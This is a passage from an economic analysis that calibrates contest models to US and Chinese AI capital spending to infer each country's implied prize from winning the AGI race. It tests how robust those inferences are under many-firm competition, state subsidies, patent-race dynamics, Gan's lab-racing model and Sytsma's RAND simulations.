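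The difference in the cost of capital is too small to explain the whole gap. In the five-year example, it makes the American prize only 1.28 times the Chinese one. To get a ratio of 5.8 from the cost of capital alone, Chinese firms would have to pay 45 percent a year, or 27.5 percent if both countries expected AGI in ten years. Alibaba does not face rates like that, though some start-ups may.

The large firms were not yet at a hard limit in early 2026 either. Their capex in the first half of the year was 208 billion yuan and their cash shortfall was 16 billion, so their existing businesses covered more than 90 percent of the capex. Financing is mostly a future problem for them, which fits the view of Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report and told the *New York Times* that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" in the long run.

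China as a country is even further from a hard limit on AI spending. AI capex is about 0.7 percent of Chinese output, compared with 2.7 percent in the United States. A Chinese government that thought winning was worth trillions could lend or give its firms far more than it does. Limited financing can explain why firms that believe in AGI spend little, but not why the state doesn't fund them more. One possible reason is that the state expects less from AGI than the founders do.

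### Many firms instead of two countries

The calibration so far treats each country as a single player, but OpenAI competes with Google as well as with Alibaba. Accounting for competition within countries changes the implied prizes more than anything else considered here.

Suppose n American firms and m Chinese firms compete for one prize under Tullock's rule, with r = 1 and equal unit costs. Write X for the total effort of all the firms. Firm i puts in xᵢ and expects to gain (xᵢ/X)Vᵢ − xᵢ. One more unit of effort raises its chance of winning by (X − xᵢ)/X², so it stops adding effort when

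Vᵢ (X − xᵢ) / X² = 1.

Rearranging gives the firm's share of total effort:

xᵢ / X = 1 − X/Vᵢ.

All the shares must add up to 1. If every American firm has the prize V_US and every Chinese firm has V_CN, total effort is therefore

X = (n + m − 1) / (n/V_US + m/V_CN).

We can infer prizes from spending by rearranging the share formula. A firm's prize equals total spending divided by the other firms' combined share of that spending.

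If each side has four equal firms and the national totals stay the same, each American firm spends $200 billion, or 21.3 percent of the total. The other seven firms account for 78.7 percent, so each American firm's prize is $939 billion/0.787, or about $1.19 trillion. Each Chinese firm spends about $35 billion, or 3.7 percent, so its prize is $939 billion/0.963, or about $0.98 trillion. The American prize is only 1.22 times the Chinese one.

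| Firms on each side | Prize of each American firm | Prize of each Chinese firm | Ratio | Ratio at which Chinese firms drop out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $6.34tn | $1.10tn | 5.8 | none |
| 2 | $1.64tn | $1.01tn | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 4 | $1.19tn | $0.98tn | 1.22 | 1.33 |
| 8 | $1.05tn | $0.96tn | 1.10 | 1.14 |

Nearly all of the change is on the American side. A single American player already makes 85 percent of all the effort, so spending another dollar gains it little and is worthwhile only if the prize is enormous. If there are four American firms, each makes just 21 percent and can still take a lot from its rivals, including the other three American firms, so a much smaller prize is enough. A Chinese firm is in almost the same position, since its rivals make 96 percent of the effort, compared with 79 percent for an American firm's rivals. The number of Chinese firms hardly matters.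 With four American firms and eight Chinese ones, the ratio is 1.25.

#### Small differences with large effects

A difference of 22 percent in the prize can produce a nearly sixfold difference in spending because Chinese firms are close to dropping out of the contest. A firm takes part only if its prize is larger than total spending. Without Chinese competition, the four American firms would together spend $895 billion, three quarters of the prize each sees. If the Chinese prize fell by about 8 percent, from $975 billion to $895 billion, Chinese firms would spend nothing.

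This is a problem for the forward calculation in the last section. Under the central beliefs there, the American prize was 3.4 times that of an application-focused China and 2.5 times that of an AGI-focused one. With four firms on each side, the model predicts no Chinese spending at either ratio. Capital Group's figures also show Chinese spending at between an eighth and a seventh of American spending in both 2025 and 2026, while the totals nearly doubled. If Chinese firms were this close to dropping out, the two countries' prizes must have grown at almost exactly the same rate. That's possible, but it is a reason to doubt the simplest version of the many-firm model.

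Cost differences no longer cancel out when there are more than two players. If all eight firms compete for the same prize and effort costs Chinese firms 24 percent more per unit, the American firms spend 5.8 times as much as the Chinese firms. The earlier rough comparison of spending and computing power put China's cost disadvantage at 25 to 50 percent, so a penalty at the bottom of that range could account for the whole gap without any difference in beliefs. The close match is partly luck, because the penalty needed to explain the gap depends on the number of firms. It would be 75 percent with two firms on each side and only 10 percent with eight.

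#### What one world prize assumes

The 1.22 result depends on an American firm losing as much when another American firm wins as when a Chinese firm wins. This is roughly right if the firm wants to own the first AGI, but wrong if the whole country shares the prize, as it would with military superiority.

If the prize is entirely national, each American firm cares only about the combined American chance of winning. An extra dollar from one firm raises that chance by the same small amount as it would if America were a single player, so the ratio returns to 5.8. Each firm would also have to gain $6.3 trillion from any American victory, even a competitor's, which no company could plausibly expect. If another American firm's victory is worth half as much to a firm as its own, the ratio is 1.9.

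The ratio also returns to 5.8 if American firms compete only with one another for customers at home and in allied countries, and Chinese firms compete only with one another for customers in China. With four firms in each contest, the implied prizes are $1.07 trillion for the American contest and $185 billion for the Chinese one. In this case the countries are not racing each other, and neither country's spending responds to the other's. The prizes might differ only because China's home market is poorer and customers there pay less for software.

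The situation is probably a mix of all three. Alibaba and Google both sell cloud services abroad, Chinese laboratories give away models that American companies use, and governments care about the national result. The estimated prize ratio could therefore range from about 1.2 to 5.8 on the same spending data, depending only on the number of players assumed and before accounting for chips or finance.

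### State direction

In the models so far, whoever pays for the computing power also expects to win the prize. This need not be true of Chinese state firms. Three of the 13 firms in Rhodium's survey are state telecom operators (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom), and their managers may build data centres because a government plan requires it.

A calibration that ignores a state subsidy overstates the Chinese firm's prize. If the state pays a quarter of the cost, the firm spends until the last dollar of capex brings it 75 cents. Its prize is then three quarters of the baseline figure, or about $830 billion, and the ratio of the American prize to the Chinese one rises from 5.8 to 7.7. Ignoring a chip limit has the opposite effect and understates the Chinese prize. Whether the subsidized quarter belongs in China's national prize depends on why the state paid it. A subsidy meant to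 win the AI race is some evidence of the state's expectations, unlike one meant to keep a province's builders in work.

Investors probably have mixed motives for much of this spending. CSIS reports that Chinese subsidies tend to go to whole sectors instead of chosen firms, and that 80 percent of the competition for support is local. Local governments attract more competitors than the market can support, and profits fall. In electric cars, where this has gone furthest, total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. If the same happens in AI, Chinese firms could together spend more than any of them thinks wise.

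Subsidies can also reduce private investment. According to CSIS, about a third of subsidised industries get support for only one year, and about a quarter get it for more than a decade. Investors can't tell how long support will last, so they demand a higher return and undervalue firms that depend on it. A policy meant to raise spending therefore makes capital more expensive, which in the calibration again looks like a later expected arrival date for advanced AI.

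What the state spends money on matters as much as how much it spends. Rhodium expects that even a more aggressive state effort would concentrate on chips rather than frontier laboratories. One channel is guidance funds, which use public money to draw private investors into industries the government favours, but Rhodium leaves open how much support they will provide and for how long. Rhodium's AI total of $139 billion mostly excludes public money for chipmakers other than Huawei, such as SMIC. The total therefore understates China's effort if that money is part of a long race for AGI, but most of the money should stay out of the calculation if Beijing wants the chips for cars, phones and missiles.

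American policy shapes investment too. CSIS cites the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel as a sign that it now tends to back particular companies. But the largest American spenders are private firms, so state direction makes the Chinese figure harder to interpret than the American one.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

The most useful test would be a sudden rise in the number of chips China can buy. If China already spends as much as it wants, extra chips at current prices would go unsold or replace domestic ones, and total spending would stay near $139 billion. If chip supply is limiting its spending, Chinese firms would buy all the chips on offer and still want more.

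The August deliveries of H200s were a small version of this. Tencent, which had been short of chips and was one of the first recipients, raised its capex from 59 billion yuan in the second quarter to 81.4 billion in the third, an increase of 38 percent. Alibaba, which makes its own chips, cut its capex by nearly a fifth. We would expect this pattern if a shortage of chips had been limiting Tencent's spending, but it is weak evidence. Capex varies a lot from quarter to quarter, and some of Tencent's large second-quarter prepayments may have become capex when the equipment arrived. Also, Nvidia's licensed sales to all of China came to about 16 billion yuan, less than Tencent's increase alone.

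Since November the test has run in reverse, with Nvidia's shipments stopped and rented chips harder to get. Rhodium made its 2027 spending forecast of $193 billion in September, before either change. If spending falls short of that while the firms still have money to spend, it would suggest that chips were the limit. If spending meets the forecast, chips could still be the limit, because firms competing for the same Huawei processors may pay more for them. Chip counts would therefore be more informative than spending.

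Financing limits should affect some firms more than others. Young laboratories that fund themselves by selling shares would cut back first after a fall in share prices like that of the STAR 50, while the state telecom operators would keep investing. How firms use their cash is also evidence. A company that raises money and buys chips was probably short of money, whereas one that spends its cash on buying back shares probably wasn't, so its modest AI budget is better evidence of what it expects from AI.

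The price that Chinese buyers pay for smuggled chips could be used to estimate the hidden prize. In the two-player model, another dollar's worth of computing power at the normal price would be worth exactly $1 to China if its prize were $1.1 trillion, and $5.80 if its prize were $6.3 trillion. If a buyer regularly paid double the normal price for a complete system, that would imply a Chinese prize of about $2.2 trillion. This estimate would be rough at best, because the keenest buyer may value chips far more than the country as a whole does. But unlike the spending ratio, a black-market price could distinguish a country that wants few chips from one that can't get them.

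## How far the predictions depend on parameters and assumptions

Chip shortages, expensive finance, competition within each country and the choice of model can all change what spending implies about beliefs. The baseline result, an 85 percent American chance of winning and prizes of $6.3 trillion for the United States and $1.1 trillion for China, assumes Tullock's rule with r = 1. It also assumes that both countries choose once, at the same time, and judge each other's prizes correctly. Other assumptions change the size of the predictions and sometimes the direction in which one country responds to the other. Results below without a named source are new calculations and, unless noted, start from American spending of $800 billion and Chinese spending of $139 billion.

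### Varying one parameter or all of them

The simplest sensitivity test moves one parameter to each end of its range and leaves the rest at their central values. The earlier table of predicted spending ratios shows the results of this test for each country's beliefs. The test can mislead when the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another.

The discount rate affects the predicted spending ratio only if the two sides expect their payoffs at different dates. If China is AGI-focused and expects the prize five years after the Americans do, raising the rate from 3 to 20 percent increases the ratio from 1.7 to 4.1. If China is application-focused and expects its gains a year before the American prize, the same change lowers the ratio from 3.6 to 3.1.

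Monte Carlo simulation draws every parameter at random from its range, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. A Sobol index then gives the share of the variation in the results that comes from one parameter, alone or in combination with others.

The formula for the spending ratio is simple enough to calculate these indices without random draws. The calculation assumes an AGI-focused China and treats every value in the ranges of beliefs chosen earlier as equally likely (on a logarithmic scale for the benefits). Each of the two benefits then accounts for 32 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the ratio, the American date for 17 percent and the Chinese date for 14 percent. The discount rate accounts for almost nothing alone, but for more than 5 percent in combination with the dates.

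Under these assumptions, the United States outspends China in about 62 percent of cases, and the ratio falls within the plausible range of 4 to 7.5 in only about 12 percent. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not real-world probabilities. They also depend on the assumption that beliefs are independent, though people who expect AGI to be very valuable may tend to expect it soon.

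### How decisive a lead is

Different values of r can all reproduce the observed spending, but they imply different prizes.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | All-pay auction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US chance of winning | 71% | 85% | 91% |
| Implied US prize | $7.7tn | $6.3tn | $9.2tn |
| Implied Chinese prize | $1.3tn | $1.1tn | $1.6tn |
| Spending by each side if China adopts the American prize | $0.96tn | $1.59tn | $4.6tn |
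| Chinese spending if the US halves its prize | $156bn | $211bn | $278bn |
| US spending if the US halves its prize | $449bn | $607bn | $800bn |

The implied American prize varies by less than half across the table. It becomes much larger only if effort has little effect on who wins. At r = 0.1, the United States would need a prize of $32 trillion to justify its spending, and would still win only 54 percent of the time.

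The cost of belief convergence is far more sensitive to r. When two players have equal prizes, each spends an eighth of the prize at r = 0.5, a quarter at r = 1 and half in the all-pay auction. The prediction for a China that shares American beliefs therefore varies almost fivefold.

If the United States halves its prize, China spends 12 to 100 percent more, depending on the column. In the all-pay auction, average American spending doesn't fall, because it depends only on the Chinese prize.

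The all-pay figures are averages, because each side's bid is random. With prizes this unequal, the Tullock model also has no equilibrium in fixed efforts once r, which measures how decisive the race is, exceeds about 1.14. A modeller who believes the race is more decisive than that can learn little from a single year's spending.

Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya survey four ways of justifying a success function from more basic assumptions and find that all four can justify the family containing Tullock's rule. That is a reason to take the rule seriously, but it doesn't establish which value of r is realistic.

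Gan's calibration provides indirect evidence about r. In it, a lab that halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent of its computing power arrives about four months later, which lowers its odds against a rival by a factor of about 1.36. Under Tullock's rule, halving effort has the same effect when r is about 0.44. This favours the left-hand column, but only weakly, because Gan chose the sensitivity of the contest to make labs race at an assumed speed.

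### The discount rate, effort and the loser's payoff

The next table shows the spending predicted from the central beliefs for an AGI-focused China, with r = 1. The range for effort comes from the earlier estimates that the United States has five to nine times China's computing power, depending partly on whether what China accesses remotely counts as Chinese.

| Change from the central case | US–China spending ratio | US chance | Combined spending |
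| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.5 | 71% | $2.6tn |
| China expects copying to close half of the gap between winning and losing | 4.9 | 83% | $1.5tn |
| China expects copying to close three quarters of it | 9.9 | 91% | $0.8tn |
| Discount rate of 3% | 1.7 | 64% | $4.7tn |
| Discount rate of 20% | 4.1 | 80% | $1.1tn |
| A US dollar buys 13% less computing power than a Chinese dollar | 2.5 | 68% | $2.8tn |
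| A US dollar buys 56% more | 2.5 | 79% | $2.1tn |

The loser's payoff has the largest effect on the spending ratio, followed by the discount rate, and the measure of effort has no effect. For combined spending, the discount rate has the largest effect, followed by the loser's payoff and then the measure of effort. The order depends on how much of the gap one thinks copying could close. If copying could close no more than half of it, the discount rate would also have a larger effect on the ratio than the loser's payoff.

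If China expected copying to close 57 percent of the gap, the predicted ratio would equal the observed 5.8. This explanation is less demanding than a Chinese date in the late 2040s, but nobody has measured what Chinese planners expect to gain from finishing second. It also requires the two countries to disagree about how much copying would help. If both expected it to close three quarters of the gap, the ratio would stay at 2.5 and combined spending would fall to about $0.7 trillion.

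### Contests decided by the difference in effort

Under Tullock's rule, a player who makes no effort always loses to a rival who makes any. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) proposed a rule in which the odds depend on the difference between the efforts. A lead of ten units then gives the same odds whether the efforts are 20 and 10 or 120 and 110, and a side that makes no effort still has some chance of winning. Hirshleifer thought this suited conflicts where there are places of refuge, information is poor or the victor tires.

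This rule leads to a very different equilibrium. An extra unit of effort shifts the chances of winning by the same amount whichever side makes it. If a unit also costs both sides the same but their prizes differ, they can't both make a positive effort in equilibrium, because when the last unit is just worth its cost to the side with the smaller prize, the other side still gains by adding more. In Hirshleifer's example, with prizes of 400 and 100, the high-value side makes an effort of 65.8. The low-value side makes none but wins 6.7 percent of the time. Under Tullock's rule with r = 1, they would make efforts of 64 and 16.

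Hirshleifer's rule also allows peace, because neither side finds even the first unit of effort worthwhile if both prizes are small enough. If the prizes are larger but fairly close in value, at least one side has to randomise its effort.

Hirshleifer's rule with constant costs fits the United States and China badly because both spend heavily on AI. It fits better if each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. If the cost rises with the square of effort, effort is proportional to the prize and spending is proportional to the prize squared, so a spending ratio of 5.8 would imply a prize ratio of only 2.4. This result depends on Hirshleifer's rule as well as on rising costs, because under Tullock's rule with the same costs, spending would still be proportional to the prize.

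The response to a rival's surge also changes. With constant costs, a low-value player that finds it worth competing first matches its rival's increases unit for unit, then cuts its investment to zero past a critical point. A modest American increase could therefore lead China to invest more, while a slightly larger one could lead it to stop investing.

An intermediate rule uses the difference between the efforts relative to their size. *Relative difference contest success function* finds that several properties of Tullock's equilibrium survive under this rule, and that the condition for a stable pair of efforts no longer depends on the size of the prizes. The unusual results above therefore come from using the absolute difference, not from using differences in general.

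### Races in which a rival's effort raises one's own

The baseline predicts that an American retreat would raise Chinese spending and that a higher Chinese prize would raise American spending. The direction of both effects depends on the suppression built into Tullock's rule. Sorokin and Matros propose a success function with a parameter that can switch the contest to empowerment, where the leader's effort makes the trailing side's effort more effective.

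Under empowerment, more effort by the trailing side also makes the leader's effort less effective, because one side's gain in probability is the other's loss. Both baseline responses then reverse, so an American retreat would lower Chinese spending and a Chinese surge would lower American spending. Sorokin and Matros find that private information about costs reduces effort under suppression and increases it under empowerment.

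The timing of payments in a patent race can also reverse the Chinese response. In the economist Glenn Loury's 1979 model, a patent race that reduces to a Tullock contest, each firm pays a lump sum at the start. *Market structure and innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) adds a cost that firms keep paying until one of them succeeds. Facing more rivals makes each firm invest less in Loury's model but more in Lee and Wilde's.

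*Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) uses a version that makes the reason clear. A firm's effort depends on the prize minus the value of still being in the race. A faster rival lowers that value because the rival may soon end the race, so the firm has more to gain by succeeding now and raises its effort.

The firms in Doraszelski's model are identical, but the same equations work with unequal prizes. Suppose the United States and China spend $800 billion and $139 billion a year, discount at 10 percent, and expect the race to last five years on average, and that costs rise with the square of effort. The prizes that would explain their spending are then $16.4 trillion and $5.3 trillion, a ratio of 3.1. Expected lengths of one to ten years give ratios between 2.8 and 3.8, so the disagreement about the prize is also smaller in this model than in Tullock's.

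If the United States halved its prize in this race, American spending would fall from $800 billion to $264 billion a year. Chinese spending would fall slightly, from $139 billion to $131 billion, whereas in the baseline it would rise to $211 billion. This reversal applies to annual spending, which capex measures. China's total spending would still rise, because the race would last about seven years instead of five. If China adopted the American prize, each side would spend about $980 billion a year.

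#### Two kinds of copying

The reversal also depends on what the loser gets. Doraszelski shows that a rival's effort makes a firm work harder only if coming second is worth less than staying in the race. Otherwise, the firm would rather slow down and let its rival finish. In an example with no reward for the loser, each firm makes about twice the effort that would be best for the two together. If the loser can copy the winner at once and for free, each makes little more than half the effort that would be best for the two together.

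The baseline predicts that China would spend more after an American retreat. With Chinese spending of $139 billion a year, a discount rate of 10 percent and the same cost curve, this prediction holds if China expects to gain more than about $1.4 trillion from coming second and adopting American AGI. That threshold is only 7 percent of one year's Chinese output.

Two kinds of copying therefore have opposite effects on Chinese effort. If China expects to copy the finished technology, American effort gives it a reason to wait. If Chinese laboratories learn from American research during the race, American effort can make their work more productive and give them a reason to do more of it. Both probably happen, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

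It is also unclear whether lump sums or running costs describe AI better. A data-centre building is close to a lump sum, but companies keep paying for electricity, staff and new chips, and could stop if somebody won. Running costs seem at least as realistic as lump sums for comparing annual capex, so the predicted Chinese response to an American retreat is weak.

These patent race models assume that past research has no effect on today's chance of success. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* drops this assumption, and in its model followers keep competing only if they can hope to become the favourite. Under that model, steady Chinese investment would suggest that China expects an opportunity to overtake the US.

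### Moving first

American companies began building on a large scale earlier, so they may have committed to their spending before China chose its own. In that case, China responded to $800 billion of American spending that it could see and the United States could not take back. China's implied prize is still $1.1 trillion, because $139 billion is still its best reply. But the implied American prize falls from $6.3 trillion to $1.9 trillion, because the spending also discourages China, so a smaller prize is enough to justify it. The prizes then differ by a factor of only 1.7.

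The American response to a change in Chinese beliefs also reverses. If China came to believe that the prize was worth the same $1.9 trillion, the United States would cut its commitment from $800 billion to $470 billion, whereas under simultaneous choice it would spend more. China would raise its own commitment to $470 billion. A rival with more to gain is harder to discourage, so heavy early spending would no longer be worthwhile for the United States.

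If China had moved first, its prize would be $1.9 trillion and the American prize would stay at $6.3 trillion. *Optimal Sequential Contests* finds that earlier movers invest more, and that total investment rises as firms learn more about what others have already done. Secrecy about data-centre plans could therefore reduce total spending.

### Misjudging the other side's beliefs

A prize of $3.2 trillion, about half the baseline figure, would be enough to justify American companies' spending if they wrongly expected China to match their $800 billion. An analyst who assumed that the companies had predicted Chinese spending correctly would then overestimate how much they expected from AI.

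Misjudging the rival's prize has opposite effects on a favourite and an underdog. If the United States wrongly believed that China's prize had doubled, it would raise its spending to $1,214 billion. That is more than China's whole prize, so China would do best to drop out once it saw the increase. If China wrongly believed that the American prize had doubled, it would cut its spending from $139 billion to $81 billion. Exaggerated talk about the rival's ambitions would therefore encourage American spending and discourage Chinese spending, at least under Tullock's rule.

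China might also treat American spending as evidence about AI, suspecting that the Americans know something it doesn't. If its beliefs didn't change, China's best reply to American spending of $1 trillion would be to cut its own spending to about $50 billion. But if the American increase raised the value China places on winning by more than 18 percent, China would increase its spending to above $139 billion instead of cutting it.

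### Gan's calibration

In Gan's model, three identical labs race through a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If this period lasts less than about 13 months, the labs do not choose the 50 percent research share that Gan imposes at any level of contest sensitivity.

A month's delay has two opposite effects on danger. It gives researchers time to learn how to make AI safer, but also adds a month of exposure to dangerous systems. With an 18-month takeoff, each month of delay lowers danger by 10.8 percent through learning and raises it by 2.6 percent through exposure. With a 9-month takeoff, the effect of learning is about the same, but exposure raises danger by 6.4 percent a month because the same total danger is spread over fewer months. A research share of 50 percent then becomes the worst choice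 for a lab whose rivals choose it. The lab would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible.

Despite the failure to fit, the model predicts heavy investment in research if takeoff is short. When Gan keeps the sensitivity at its original value, labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put 95 percent of their computing power into research, the most the model allows, compared with 33 percent for a 36-month takeoff. Halving the sensitivity lowers the research share from 50 percent to 8 percent, and doubling it raises the share to 95 percent.

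The fit also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. Labs then have so little reason to slow down that they would put in more than 50 percent even with no contest.

Gan's main finding depends on the order in which one removes the causes of racing, because each cause strengthens the other. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. If each lab already counts all the danger its own research adds, removing the contest closes only 39 percent. When the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the figures fall to 69 and 20 percent.

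In the model, whether rivals slow down or speed up when a lab slows depends on the parameters. When labs are nearly equal, a lab slows in response to a rival's slowdown if the contested prize is large compared with what each lab keeps whether it wins or not. Gan's baseline values are exactly at the threshold, where a small slowdown has no effect on rivals. With two players who have equal chances, Gan's formula implies that each always slows when the other does. But if the trailing player has a 15 percent chance, as China does in the baseline here, it speeds up when the leader slows, unless the contested prize is more than about 30 times what each side keeps whether it wins or not.

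### Sytsma's simulations

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, examines whether an early lead in AGI would fade or grow. Its model tracks the gaps between a leading and a trailing economy in the quality of AI, its use and the hardware to run it. Better AI can lead to wider use, wider use can teach developers how to improve AI, and the extra income can pay for more hardware. Copying and catch-up investment counteract these feedback loops.

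There is little evidence for the values of many parameters, so Sytsma draws them at random from wide ranges. The ranges below include those for the parameters that matter most for whether a lead grows.

| Parameter | Range |
| --- | --- |
| Yearly growth of a lead in AI quality through its own feedback (negative if it shrinks) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| Yearly growth of a lead in AI use | −0.36 to −0.09 |
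| Yearly growth of a lead in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| Strength of learning from use | 0 to 1 |
| Strength of the effect of quality on use | 0 to 1 |
| Strength of the effect of income on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| Productivity of AI compared with a human | 1 to 16 times |

The simulations combine these draws with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and with fast or slow investment. Depending on the combination, the economies converge in 20 to 24 percent of cases. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining 16 to 38 percent, the system is unstable but the gap stays below 100 times, and the leader's income is on average only about 30 percent higher after 20 years.

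A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common but hardly changes how often the economies converge. With fast investment, a 3-month head start leads to a hundredfold gap in 46 percent of cases, and a 24-month head start in 62 percent.

The share of cases that converge depends heavily on the range assumed for feedback in AI quality. Values are drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent are positive, and any positive value makes the system diverge. Most of the divergence therefore follows from the choice of range. If the upper limit were 0.10, only a quarter of draws would be positive, and the share that converge would rise from 21 to 42 percent.

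Sytsma derives the upper limit by assuming that AI quadruples the speed of software progress, that half of software progress matters for overall quality, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after copying. With the other assumptions unchanged, a limit of 0.10 would mean the leader keeps about 5 percent of the speed-up. Nobody knows whether 5 or 25 percent is closer to the truth.

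Sytsma also varies other assumptions. Lowering capital's share of income from 30 to 10 percent changes the share of diverging cases by less than a percentage point, and measuring extreme dominance by a 50-fold gap changes the result by about one point. These checks suggest that the results don't depend much on those assumptions, but they don't test the range for feedback in AI quality. Drawing parameters at random avoids the main weakness of changing one at a time, but the results still depend on the ranges chosen.

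Neither model includes differing beliefs. Gan's labs agree about the prize and the danger, and Sytsma's economies invest by fixed rules, so they hold no beliefs about AI. The simulations can still help explain where differing beliefs might come from. If Americans expect an early lead to grow and the Chinese expect it to fade, the Americans expect a much larger prize, even if both expect the same technology on the same date.

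### Robust and fragile predictions

The table compares the main predictions across the models calculated above. It assumes that neither side faces a hard limit on chips or money.

| Prediction | Where it holds | What changes it | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The country with the larger prize spends more | Tullock's rule, the all-pay auction, the patent race and either order of moves | Serious misjudgement of the rival | Robust |
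| The United States is more likely to win | Chances of 71% to 91% as r varies | Measuring effort by data-centre capacity lowers the baseline 85% to 66% | Direction robust, number rough |
| China would spend more if it adopted the American prize | Every model with a calculated response | The new level ranges from $0.47 trillion to $4.6 trillion | Direction robust, size fragile |
| A higher Chinese prize raises American spending | Tullock's rule, the all-pay auction and the patent race | Reverses if the US commits first or under empowerment | Uncertain |
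| An American retreat raises annual Chinese spending | Tullock's rule, the all-pay auction and a US first move | Reverses in a patent race with little reward for second place, under empowerment, or if China learns enough from US spending | Fragile |
| The American prize is 5.8 times the Chinese one | Tullock's rule at any r and the all-pay auction | 3.1 in the patent race, 2.4 under Hirshleifer's rule with rising costs, 1.7 if the US moves first, 1.2 with four firms on each side | Fragile |
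| The American prize is about $6 trillion | $6.3 trillion to $9.2 trillion from r = 0.5 to the all-pay auction | $1.9 trillion if the US moves first, $3.2 trillion if it expects China to match it, $16.4 trillion in a five-year patent race | Fragile |
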